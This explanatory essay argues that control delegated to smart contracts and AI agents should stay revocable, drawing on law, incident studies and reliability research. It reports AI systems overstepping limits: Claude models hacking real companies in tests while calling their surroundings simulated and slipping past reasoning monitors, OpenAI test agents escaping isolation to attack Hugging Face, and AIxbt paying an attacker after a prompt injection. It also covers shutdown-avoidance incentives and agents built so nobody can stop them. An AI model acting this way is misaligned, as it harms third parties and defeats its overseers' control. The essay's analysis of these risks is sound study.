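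Even then she may miss something. When the Ethereum Foundation warned of the weakness in Tornado Cash's cryptography, nobody could repair the existing pools.

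## Whether the argument extends to AI agents

A programmer can work out what the old Tornado Cash pools will do by reading their code. This is harder with AI agents, because most of them run on language models, which developers train on large amounts of text instead of writing out the behavior line by line. The usual arguments for leaving harmful programs alone assume that the program is fixed, and they depend partly on features that a trained model lacks.

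### No line to point to

The fault in the escrow program was one backwards test. Ben found it by reading the code, Ana could show it to a judge, and the developer could correct it by changing a line. Suppose the developer replaces the test with an AI agent that reads the delivery company's reports and messages from buyers and sellers, then decides whether to pay. Ben ships nothing but writes that he left the parcels with a neighbor, and the agent pays him.

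The agent also runs on code, and the code worked, but most of what that code does is arithmetic on billions of numbers produced by training, and none of them is a rule to believe a seller who mentions a neighbor. *When code isn't law* (Judge, Nitzberg and Russell, 2025) argues that regulators cannot directly audit such systems against rules, because their behavior "emerges unpredictably from training rather than intentional design". The agent would also have been following its code if it had refused to pay Ben. "It did what the code says" is therefore true whatever the agent does, so it doesn't identify a standard that Ana could have accepted when she deposited her money.

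The difference is partly one of degree, since a defender could point out that The DAO's code also surprised the people who wrote it. But after the theft, programmers could explain exactly which step came too late, and both sides accepted the explanation. They disagreed about whether the result should stand. Nobody can give a comparable explanation of why the agent believed Ben, or be sure that it would believe him again if he changed a few words.

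Ana might still agree to accept the agent's decisions, much as companies agree to accept an arbitrator's. I think this is the best version of the consent argument for agents, because it doesn't require a readable rule. But someone who accepts an arbitrator expects an honest attempt to settle the dispute, and hasn't agreed to lose because the other side paid a bribe. Agents can be corrupted in a similar way. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) mentions an agent called AIxbt that sent about $100,000 worth of ether to an attacker who had slipped commands into its input. If Ben's message contained a hidden instruction to pay him, Ana's agreement to accept the agent's decisions wouldn't cover the result.

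### Whose expectations count

The trial judge in *Quoine* said the trading programs "have no mind of their own", as quoted in *What is the difference between a cryptocurrency trading platform and a kitchen*, published by the technology law society SCL, so the courts asked what the programmer had known. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on Singapore's law of mistake, points out that each step of a deterministic program traces back to a decision the programmer made. If B2C2 had used a trained model to set its prices, its programmer, Boonen, might never have chosen a price of 10 bitcoin, and the court could not have asked why he did.

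Making the model deterministic would not solve this, because its developers still wouldn't know what it would do with an untested input. The courts in *Quoine* relied on the fact that a person had chosen the rule.

The United Nations' trade law commission (UNCITRAL) has proposed another approach in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, a template that countries can adopt. The model law attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system, even if the action was unexpected, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. Under an optional article, however, the other party may not rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it. UNCITRAL's guide to the law says that this article is mainly for AI systems, for which unpredictability is "a distinguishing feature".

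Under this rule, a shop has to honor a slightly generous discount offered by its agent, but a customer can't insist on buying a $2,000 laptop for $2. The rule seems closer to Mance's dissent in *Quoine* than to the majority's view, because it doesn't depend on what a programmer foresaw. People can still agree to accept every output, but that isn't the model law's default.

### Planning around an agent

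The argument from reliability needs a system whose behavior people can predict. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, studied agents that operate ordinary software, and noted that an agent can complete a task once and fail when it repeats the same task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models and measured consistency separately from success. One of their measures runs each task several times and calculates

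C = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. A task on which the agent always succeeds scores 1, and so does a task on which it always fails. Success in nine runs out of ten scores 0.64, and success in five scores 0.

By this measure the backwards escrow program is perfectly consistent, because it gets every parcel wrong. Defenders of fixed rules value this consistency because people can plan around a program that always makes the same mistake. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Newer models may narrow the gap between the two, but a company can replace the model behind an agent, and people who had learned to predict the old one would have to start again.

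People rely on employees, who don't come with readable rules either, but an employer can supervise, correct and dismiss them. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) draws on earlier work that compares an AI system's instructions to an incomplete contract. No instructions cover every situation, so the person who gave them has to keep watching and correcting the system. If an agent is like an employee, people can rely on it partly because somebody can intervene.

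Part of the argument from reliability still applies to AI agents. There is a good case for treating completed payments as final, whether a person or an agent made them, and the worries about moral hazard and abuse of power remain. But these are only reasons to be careful about intervening. People gain much less from leaving a harmful agent running when its behavior is unpredictable.

### A tip worth $450,000

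Lobstar Wilde was an agent with a Twitter account, a wallet holding $50,000 and instructions to have fun. Its owner, Nik Pash, writing as pashpashpash, told the story in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. Strangers had created a cryptocurrency in the agent's name and given the agent 5% of the tokens. It began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of these tokens and sending them to people who begged online.

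In February 2026 a software error forced Pash to restart the agent, which wiped its working memory. The agent used old transcripts to reconstruct its habit of giving, but it did not recover the fact that it already held millions of tokens. When a stranger asked for about $320 to treat an uncle's tetanus, the agent bought roughly $300 worth of tokens and only then checked its balance. It assumed that all 52 million tokens in the balance came from the new purchase and sent them to the stranger.

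Reports put the loss at around $450,000, and OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) puts it at $441,000. Both figures are the number of tokens times the market price, which would probably have collapsed if the stranger who received the tokens had tried to sell them all at once. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent 53M LOBSTAR* records that the stranger sold some of them for about $40,000.

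The wallet sent what the agent instructed it to send, and the blockchain recorded the transfer correctly, but that doesn't mean the stranger was entitled to the tokens. The UN model law covers contracts rather than gifts, but its reasoning applies quite well here, because someone who asks for $320 and receives $441,000 must realize something has gone wrong.

### Agents with cryptocurrency

Marino and Juels cite Lobstar Wilde as one of three real incidents in arguing that cryptocurrency lets AI agents do harm in new ways. Besides immutability, they point to three properties of blockchains. No bank or government has to approve a payment (sovereignty), accounts don't carry their owners' names (pseudonymity), and smart contracts let people do business without trusting each other.

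They group the resulting harms under three names. *Autonomy* means people may be unable to stop or reverse what an agent does. *Anonymity* means they may be unable to trace the harm to a particular agent, or even to tell that an agent caused it. *Automaticity* means an agent can recruit helpers by offering a reward through a smart contract, since the helpers know they will be paid. In their main example, an owner tells an agent to increase its holdings however it likes, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The scheme could keep attracting victims after the owner shut the agent down. In a later version of the example, the agent uses a smart contract to offer a bounty for killing politicians.

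The real incidents support parts of this. Lobstar Wilde shows that an agent's mistake can be hard to reverse, and AIxbt shows that an attacker can turn an agent against its owner. In the third incident, researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. Criminals have already run pyramid schemes through smart contracts, so that part of the example needs no new technology.

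The agent that starts such a scheme by itself, hides from investigators and hires killers is hypothetical. The nearest real case is Lobstar Wilde, which, after the accidental gift, paid strangers $500 each for errands such as sitting at the Lincoln Memorial for half an hour without a phone. This shows that an agent can find people willing to work for it, but these workers knew who was paying and weren't doing anything wrong.

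Marino and Juels also overstate how helpless people are when they write that no entity has the power to undo a mistaken or stolen payment. Ethereum's users undid The DAO theft, and Sui's operators froze most of what thieves took from Cetus. Near the end of their paper, they acknowledge some of the points where people can intervene, including the exchanges where people convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money and the issuers who can freeze certain tokens. They concede that these make the harms milder, and several of their proposed remedies depend on them.

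### Agents that nobody can recall

Pash could switch Lobstar Wilde off, but some developers want agents that nobody can switch off, including the person who launched them. As Hu and Fangting describe it, such an agent runs on computers provided by many independent operators, pays for them from its own wallet and keeps its keys where even its owner can't reach them. The agent stops when it runs out of money, but anyone can revive it by sending more.

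Hu and Fangting's real example is Spore.fun, an experiment that began in 2024. Its agents hold their own wallets, issue tokens to raise money and create successor agents. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) describes them as running "with no human able to reach in and stop them". However, some have died out under market pressure, and Hu and Fangting think outsiders could isolate such an agent, for example by removing it from websites or freezing its tokens.

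Most of the rest of their paper is deliberate fiction about an imaginary Ethereum standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and an heir. In the story, an owner dies and the agent goes on trading, and eventually an agent sets up a fake human heir and inherits itself. They offer the story as a way to expose problems early, and it isn't evidence that agents will behave this way. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) is a more conventional paper, but it is also making a forecast when it calls agents that support themselves without human help "a near-term possibility".

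The best argument for building an agent that no one can correct is that users may fear whoever controls it more than they fear the agent itself. The same argument supports destroying the key to a smart contract. But a smart contract without a key is still a program that anyone can inspect, and it will run the same way next year. An agent may change as it collects memories or switches to a new model, so testing it before launch is a less reliable guide to what it will do later. Its users therefore give up the possibility of correction without getting a fixed program in return.

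### Tests that reached real companies

The AI developer Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during tests of their hacking ability. In September the company added a fourth incident and assessed the models' behavior. Each model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions didn't say which systems it was allowed to attack. They said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

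Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company. It assumed the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's systems and the name matched the fictional target's. This resembles the permission claim, since the model treated access as a sign of authorization. When researchers reran parts of the test with clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

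Claude Mythos 5 worried Anthropic more. It released malicious software that 15 real systems installed, and it got into a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When researchers strengthened that evidence and reran the model, it acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked. It stopped only when they made the evidence unambiguous. In another incident, an unreleased model stopped on its own after realizing that its target was real, although it kept attacking in most of the reruns.

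In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that favored continuing. It found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the assigned task. This is partly reassuring, but it also means an agent can do serious harm while doing the job it was given. The fact that a system carried out its task is therefore weak evidence that people should accept the result.

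The evidence is limited because the models had been instructed to attempt cyberattacks and lacked the safeguards that protect released models. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. The company was also judging its own products, though it had agreed to let the outside evaluator METR investigate. In a simulated test based on the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to do severe harm about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

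### Code that limits the machine

The test instructions didn't cover the situation, and the models put finishing the task first. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Wiles, 2026) recommends the opposite default for AI systems, that "everything not permitted is unauthorized". Computational law means writing legal rules as code that a computer can run. It is the best answer to the problem of unreadable models, because people who can't read an agent's rules can still constrain it with rules they can read.

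Wiles's example is an imaginary robot guard dog called Fluffy, whose contract is part of its software. Fluffy must stop anyone who comes within 100 meters of the home at night, must stay within 200 meters of the home, and may use its taser. The program uses the time and the distances to work out which duties and permissions apply. For example, it reports a duty to stop someone who is 80 meters away at night, and a violation if Fluffy is 250 meters from home.

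This gives code a different role than it has in the permission claim. Under Wiles's default, an agent needs permission before it acts, but a permitted action can still be wrong. Similarly, a nurse needs a pass to enter the hospital pharmacy, but the pass doesn't entitle her to take the drugs home.

Many of Marino and Juels' remedies also use code as a limit. They suggest capping what agents can spend, requiring human signatures, making some transactions reversible and building kill switches into the smart contracts that agents create. They also want developers to test agents for harmful uses of cryptocurrency before release, and exchanges to watch for suspicious activity afterwards. A limit of $1,000 per payment would have blocked Lobstar Wilde's gift, even though the agent had misread its balance. But to enforce this limit, the wallet would need a reliable price for the tokens, and traders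 can distort prices, as Eisenberg did at Mango Markets. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes further systems outside the agents, including ones that link an agent's actions to a responsible person, but warns that identifying that person doesn't settle who is liable.

Writing the limits correctly is difficult. In January 2024 Wiles asked the language model GPT-4 to translate four legal statements into code. Three of the translations ran without error messages but implemented the wrong rule. One was supposed to keep satellites more than 200 kilometers from the International Space Station. The code measured distance along the Earth's surface, so a satellite 400 kilometers directly above the station would count as zero kilometers away. The study was tiny and used an old model, and newer ones will translate better. But Wiles had also checked the code, and didn't find these three errors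 until preparing the paper.

Fluffy's contract has a similar problem. It allows Fluffy to use its taser without specifying when. The program adds a condition, but neither the program nor the contract defines it. Somebody else has to decide whether the condition is met, so the rules don't cover the most dangerous decision.

A limit also has to work when the agent misjudges its situation. Wiles acknowledges that stating a rule doesn't make a machine obey it. A wallet that rejects large payments is more dependable than an instruction to avoid them, because the agent has to interpret the instruction. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test systems had actually been cut off from the internet. It also found that monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the target as simulated.

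Even a limit that works perfectly can do harm. Fluffy must stop any person who approaches the home at night, including its owner walking back from the station. She could add an exception for herself, and another for paramedics after the first emergency. But like the restaurant's ban on dogs, her rules won't cover every case, so she will also need a way to call Fluffy off.

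## Why delegated control should be revocable

Revocability is the standing ability of an identified person or body to withdraw control from a machine and make the withdrawal effective. An owner's power to call off Fluffy, the robot guard dog, is an example. A stop button provides revocability only if somebody has the authority to press it and the machine then stops. Fluffy's owner has this ability even if years pass without any need to use it.

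Anyone who gives a machine control over something important should keep a way to withdraw it, because designers can't foresee every situation the machine will meet, and some harms grow while it runs or can't be undone. People also hand over control for a purpose, and the machine's authority goes no further than that purpose. Stopping a machine is usually reversible, unlike giving up control of it for good.

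### Surprises that get worse with time

The DAO's developers misunderstood their own code, and Anthropic's testers mistakenly thought their models had no internet access. Such mistakes are common even among experts. The people with the power to stop a machine can't foresee everything either, but they don't need to, because they can respond to what has already happened. When she wrote her program, the escrow developer could not have predicted what Ben would do, but by Monday afternoon she can read about it.

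When an automated system does something unexpected, the power to stop it matters if delay would do serious harm. Refunds are enough if a vending machine occasionally drops the wrong snack. But Knight Capital lost an average of about $10 million for each minute its router ran. A malicious program that starts on one computer and copies itself from every infected computer to a new one each hour will have infected eight computers after three hours and more than a thousand after ten. Some losses also can't be undone. Repayment from the Dutch government couldn't give Chermaine Leysner back the nine years she spent disputing her debt.

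Courts and regulators are often too slow to stop harmful automated systems. Perez argues that they can stop a system once the harm is visible, but deal poorly with small harms that need interrupting before they add up, and with disasters that unfold before anyone can gather evidence. Someone closer to the system therefore needs to be given, in advance, the power to stop it.

### What agents are for

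The law of agency has long governed delegated control, in which one person, the agent, acts for another, the principal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American law that courts often follow, ties an agent's authority to what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants when the agent acts. Suppose Ana asks a neighbor to water her garden every evening while she is away, and on Wednesday a burst pipe floods it. If the neighbor waters it again on Thursday, he is following Ana's words, but he has no good reason to think she still wants him to.

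A principal can normally withdraw an agent's authority at any time, even if she promised not to, though she may have to pay for breaking the promise. An actor who dismisses her agent halfway through a two-year contract may owe him money, but he can no longer sign film contracts in her name. This suggests a way to respect people's reliance on a program without leaving it running. A developer who promised never to interfere could pause a harmful program and compensate anyone who had reasonably relied on her promise.

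Software isn't a legal agent, and the judges in *Quoine* treated the trading programs as tools. That makes revocability more important, because a human agent owes the principal loyalty and can be sued for betraying her, while a program has no duties and no money of its own to pay damages. Users could authorize a program to run as written, whatever their purpose, but that would require a kind of consent that, according to the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, people probably don't often give.

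Withdrawing authority also involves telling other people. If the actor doesn't tell the film studios that she has dismissed her agent, a studio that reasonably believes he still represents her may be able to hold her to what he signs. The owner of an AI agent has a similar problem, because the agent may have passwords, payment keys and accounts with several companies. Perez distinguishes a hard stop, which cancels the agent's identity and authorizations, from a soft stop, which takes away its permissions or tools.

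### Choices that experience can't correct

John Stuart Mill, a strong defender of individual freedom, argued in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) against letting people permanently give away control over their own lives. He thought people are usually the best judges of their own interests, largely because they learn from experience. That reason doesn't apply when someone irrevocably decides what will be good for her years later, because her judgment comes before the experience and is "not suffered to be reversed even after experience has condemned it." Mill wanted the law to be wary of permanent commitments and, if it allowed them, to let an impartial authority release people who had a good enough reason.

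In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill suggested that perhaps only agreements about money or things worth money should ever be impossible to withdraw from. This helps defenders of finality, because he might well have let Ana's completed payments stand. But someone who gives a program control of her savings for thirty years is making the kind of long commitment that worried him, even though it involves money.

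A mistaken stop is usually easier to correct than a mistaken decision to leave a system running. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez reports that the government disclosed no specific national-security finding, and that Anthropic disputed the need for the order. A method of bypassing Anthropic's safeguards had prompted the order, and the company then trained a filter to block that method. The public model was back worldwide on 1 July, less than three weeks after the withdrawal. If the order was a mistake, it seriously disrupted people who relied on the models, but only temporarily.

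Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled the value of being able to stop a machine in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose an AI agent that manages Ana's savings is considering a trade. It calculates a 60% chance that the trade will suit her, which would be worth $40 to her, and a 40% chance that it won't, which would cost her $50. If the agent trades without asking, she gains $4 on average (60% × $40 − 40% × $50). If it lets her decide, and she can tell whether the trade suits her, she will allow the good trades and block the bad ones. She then gains $24 on average (60% × $40). In general,

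E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

where U is what the action is worth to the person, 0 is the value of doing nothing, and E is the average over the possibilities the agent considers. The left side is the value of letting the person decide, and the right side is the best the agent can do alone.

The result depends on how good Ana's judgment is. If she is right only half the time, letting her decide is worth just $2, and she would do better to leave the agent alone. In this example, her veto is worth having only if she is right more than about 55% of the time. It would gain her nothing if the agent already had full information about what suited her. The calculation supports revocability when machines have incomplete information about what people want and people can judge reasonably well, but it doesn't show that people should always make the final decision.

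### Ulysses and the time lock

People sometimes have good reasons to give up the power to reverse a decision. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and tells them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. He knows the song will impair his judgment, so he makes sure he can't act on it while he listens.

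The story of Ulysses tied to the mast is a good objection to the idea that people should always be able to revoke their decisions on the spot. It is a weaker objection to revocability itself, because he was bound only until the ship had passed the Sirens, and his crew could have cut him loose sooner if the ship had started to sink. He briefly gave up his own power to end the arrangement and left it with a crew who couldn't hear the song.

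In the nineteenth century, robbers forced American bank cashiers to open safes at night, so banks fitted time locks that nobody could open until morning. The locks protected the cashiers as well as the money, since threatening them achieved nothing. A developer who fears that thieves or officials will force her to misuse a pause key could likewise require several people to approve its use, or announce changes to a program a week before they take effect.

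A delay can't solve every such problem. Users of a privacy service may fear the same government next year as they do today, so their developer has a reason to give up control permanently. But her decision binds future users as well as herself. The philosopher Jon Elster, who made Ulysses a standard example of self-binding, later pointed out that people who write constitutions are often binding others. The more people a permanent decision binds without asking them, the less it resembles self-binding.

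### Powers that a borrower can't cancel

The law does allow some irrevocable powers. In *Hunt v. Rousmanier's Administrators*, a US Supreme Court case from 1823, Rousmanier borrowed money from Hunt and authorized him to sell Rousmanier's shares in two ships if the loan went unpaid. Chief Justice John Marshall said that Rousmanier could not have revoked this power while he lived. Otherwise he could have taken Hunt's money and then canceled the protection Hunt had received in return. But Marshall held that the power ended when Rousmanier died, because Hunt had no interest in the ships themselves.

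Many smart contracts secure loans, as Hunt's power did. A lending program may hold a borrower's ether and sell it if the price falls too far. If the borrower could stop the sale whenever she liked, nobody would lend to her. It is therefore better to give the power to stop a program to someone who doesn't gain from stopping it, such as a court or a committee with published rules, than to everyone the program affects.

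The kind of power in Hunt is irrevocable because it protects the person who holds it, and it ends when the borrower repays the loan. A lending program has no money at stake, so only the lenders' interests could justify not stopping it. Lenders have a good claim to repayment, but not to having a broken program sell the borrower's ether at a hundredth of its price.

### Stopping safely

Stopping a chemical plant or an oil refinery abruptly can be dangerous. Some reactions give off heat, which pumps carry away. If a worker cuts the power to the whole plant, the pumps stop but the reaction continues, and the vessel may burst. Operators instead have to shut the equipment down in a particular order. Perez calls this a sequenced shutdown and contrasts it with an escalator, which anyone can usually stop safely. On a railway, one halted train can hold up others across the network.

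Stopping an automated trading system halfway can also be dangerous. An operator who stopped a trading agent between a purchase and the matching sale could cause the same kind of loss that the Peraire-Bueno brothers' victims suffered.

This is a reason to plan, before anyone relies on a machine, how it will stop. An international standard for machinery distinguishes three kinds of stop: cutting the power at once, bringing the machine to a controlled halt and then cutting the power, and bringing it to a controlled halt with the power left on. An AI agent might similarly finish or cancel its current transaction, refuse new work and leave a list of unfinished tasks for a person. The escrow program is simpler to stop, because the developer only has to hold back the payments, and the ether stays where it is.

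### Machines that work around the switch

An AI agent might look for ways to disable the controls people use to stop it, because almost any task is harder to finish once the agent is switched off. This could happen even if nobody trained the agent to value its own survival.

No finite penalty guarantees that an agent will obey a stop command, according to a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that Perez cites. If an agent scores all its goals in the same points and loses a million for disobeying, it will still disobey to finish a task worth two million. To guarantee obedience, designers would have to give the stop command absolute priority, much as a dictionary puts every word beginning with A before every word beginning with B, whatever letters follow.

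Other researchers have found ways to weaken the incentive. One is to keep the agent uncertain about its goals, so that it treats a stop command as information about what people want. None of these methods is robust yet. Perez concludes that people also need limits outside the agent that work without its cooperation.

An incident in July 2026 supports that advice. During an OpenAI test of hacking ability, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another set up a message board and reached the open internet. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The agents escaped their test environment rather than resisting a shutdown order, so the incident is only indirect evidence about shutdown. But it shows that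 a developer's formal authority over its agents is of little use if the developer doesn't know what they are doing.

### 1,213 incidents

Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, studied how often people stop AI systems that are causing harm. He used two language models from different companies to independently classify about 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Both models followed rules he had fixed in advance. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system.

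When a harmful system could have been stopped but wasn't, the obstacle depended on the kind of harm. For informational, economic and social harms, such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, people mostly had a practical way to intervene, but nobody had clear authority to use it. For physical harms and AI agents, the technical means were mostly missing. Adding a stop button to a car or a robot may therefore prevent accidents, but adding one to a risk-scoring program may do little unless somebody also has the authority to press it.

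The 80% figure is uncertain. If an engineer notices a fault and turns a system off before it hurts anyone, the incident may never reach a public database, so successful stops are probably undercounted. In other cases there may have been little left to stop, as when a criminal makes one fake recording and uses it the same day. Using two models from rival companies reduces the risk that one model's quirks determined the results, but models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. The two models also had to judge whether someone could have stopped the system, which is hard to tell from an incident report.

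Surprisingly, people stopped systems with more autonomy more often, even though, among the systems nobody stopped, those with more autonomy more often lacked a technical means of stopping them. Perhaps a car that drives into a wall is easier to notice than a program that unfairly rejects loan applications, but the pattern alone doesn't establish the cause.

Perez also surveyed forty laws, policies and company frameworks on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully explained how people should coordinate a stop, what they should preserve, or when they may restart it. No American instrument specifically about AI gave anyone the power to halt a running system. He proposes several legal reforms, including a duty to maintain the means of stopping AI agents.

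### Stop buttons in European law

The European Union has gone further than most governments. Article 14(4)(e) of its AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can intervene or halt them "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The safe-state requirement addresses the danger of abrupt stops. The Act also requires organizations that use such a system to suspend it if they have reason to think it poses certain risks. But Perez complains that the Act doesn't settle who may order a suspension, what evidence they need, or when the system may run again.

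The stop requirement doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect for many systems in August 2026, but the EU postponed it in an amendment that Digital Policy Alert records as in force from 27 July. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

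Even then, the requirement might not cover a scheme like Robodebt. The Act defines AI partly by its ability to infer how to produce an output. A program that only divides annual income by 26 probably doesn't qualify, but the people who received false debts still needed someone to stop it.

Article 36 of the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires a way to safely terminate or interrupt smart contracts, in particular to prevent further accidental transactions. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, it also requires access controls and an archive of the code and its transactions. The article covers only smart contracts used to carry out data-sharing agreements, so it wouldn't help Ana. It also allows completed payments to stand. But a developer can't comply if no one can stop her program, so the article conflicts with the strictest form of immutability.

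The European Commission proposed removing these requirements in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, another law firm's analysis, explains that the Commission would rely on technical standards instead, and expected the change to pass. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed their position on the package, which they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus*, a Swedish business federation's report from 7 December 2026, says that the Parliament's work on the proposal has paused because its largest group is divided. Article 36 therefore remains law, but European lawmakers may remove its requirement that smart contracts be stoppable while keeping a similar one for AI.

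In *Human Control over Automation*, Koulu (2020) questioned the EU's confidence in human oversight, arguing that its early AI policy documents ignored research showing how poorly people can control automated systems. She also found that many legal scholars value human involvement for reasons other than catching mistakes. The philosopher John Danaher, for example, holds that a decision-making procedure is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it. This kind of argument could still hold even if machines came to make better decisions than people.

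### Handing decisions to AI

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which sets out how the company's Claude models should think and behave, says Anthropic expects to let AI systems do more by themselves as people come to trust them. It says that giving them irrevocable forms of high-stakes power is a much larger step that calls for "extreme caution", and that the company wants to avoid taking it now wherever possible. It also asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human efforts to correct or stop it, because training is imperfect and a model may have bad values without knowing it.

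That is much the same argument as the one from designers' limited foresight. The constitution states what the company wants, but can't guarantee how a model will behave. It also allows that people might one day have good reasons to give AI such power.

In November 2026, AI executives argued publicly about whether humans should hand authority to AI. Citing people familiar with internal discussions, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. According to the report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a February interview that he wanted AI to take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", though he thought society would need time to adapt. He had also said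 that in many cases people would want to stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trained Claude not to undermine oversight.

Amodei answered the same day that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI and that it was absurd to suggest he did. He said the report had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He wanted AI to remain subject to democratic processes, and wrote that gains in efficiency or security would never justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed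 views on letting it drive cars, design cancer drugs or write software by itself.

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Anthropic's CEO accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Axios stood by its reporting, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks.

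The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Axios reported what some employees believed and what Amodei had said about particular kinds of decisions, while he denied wanting AI to govern people. His distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but it doesn't settle the questions raised by the February remark, since many life-critical decisions fall between the two. A hospital program that decides which patient gets the last intensive care bed completes a task but also exercises power over people who may not have agreed to it.

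It would help to ask whether people could reverse each decision. Supporters of handing over more authority, as Mills describes them, compare it to letting autonomous cars drive once they are safer than humans. The lives saved are a strong argument for using the cars, but not for making the change permanent. If a software update made the cars dangerous, a city would want to be able to take them off the road.

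People can also lose that ability without deciding to give it up. Anthropic said Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September, according to The Straits Times. The company can still tell Claude to stop, but the longer its engineers go without writing code themselves, the harder it may become for them to take over. Similarly, a city could ban autonomous cars in an afternoon, but if most residents had never learned to drive, it would need years to make the ban practical.

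## What can go wrong when people override machines

A city that can take autonomous cars off its roads might do so after one widely reported crash, even if the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. It might also ignore a real fault for months. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes both tendencies. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even when it predicts better than people do. Automation bias is the tendency to go along with a machine that is wrong. Training people to be more suspicious of machines would reduce automation bias but could make algorithm aversion worse.

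### Bail judges and a risk score

American judges often use a computer's risk estimate when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 such cases, decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of a new arrest and on the risk of missing a court date, then recommended release or detention. Judges could overrule it for any reason. They overruled 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

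Comparing the judges with the algorithm was difficult because lenient judges release riskier people, more of whom are arrested again. The researchers therefore compared them at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 out of 100 defendants, they compared the results with those for the 80 the algorithm rated safest. The judge had jailed some of the people the algorithm chose, so nobody could observe what they would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this from similar defendants whom other judges had released.

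On average, the judges' overrides increased the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% would have done no worse by choosing their overrides at random.

The better judges overruled the algorithm at least as often as the others, but they made better use of information it lacked. In a survey, they reported giving more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges reported giving more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. A city that banned autonomous cars because of one crash would be reacting in much the same way.

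This is good evidence that overrides did harm in that court, since it comes from real decisions and measures the outcome the law told judges to consider. But the judges usually made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, so the study is weak evidence of how well they would do with more time. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) adds that accuracy may not be a court's only goal, because people may think it fairer for a human to consider each case. It suggests letting judges override a score when the data contain an error or the case is unusual. A judge doesn't need to be better than the algorithm at predicting crime to notice that a score includes a conviction belonging to another man with the same name.

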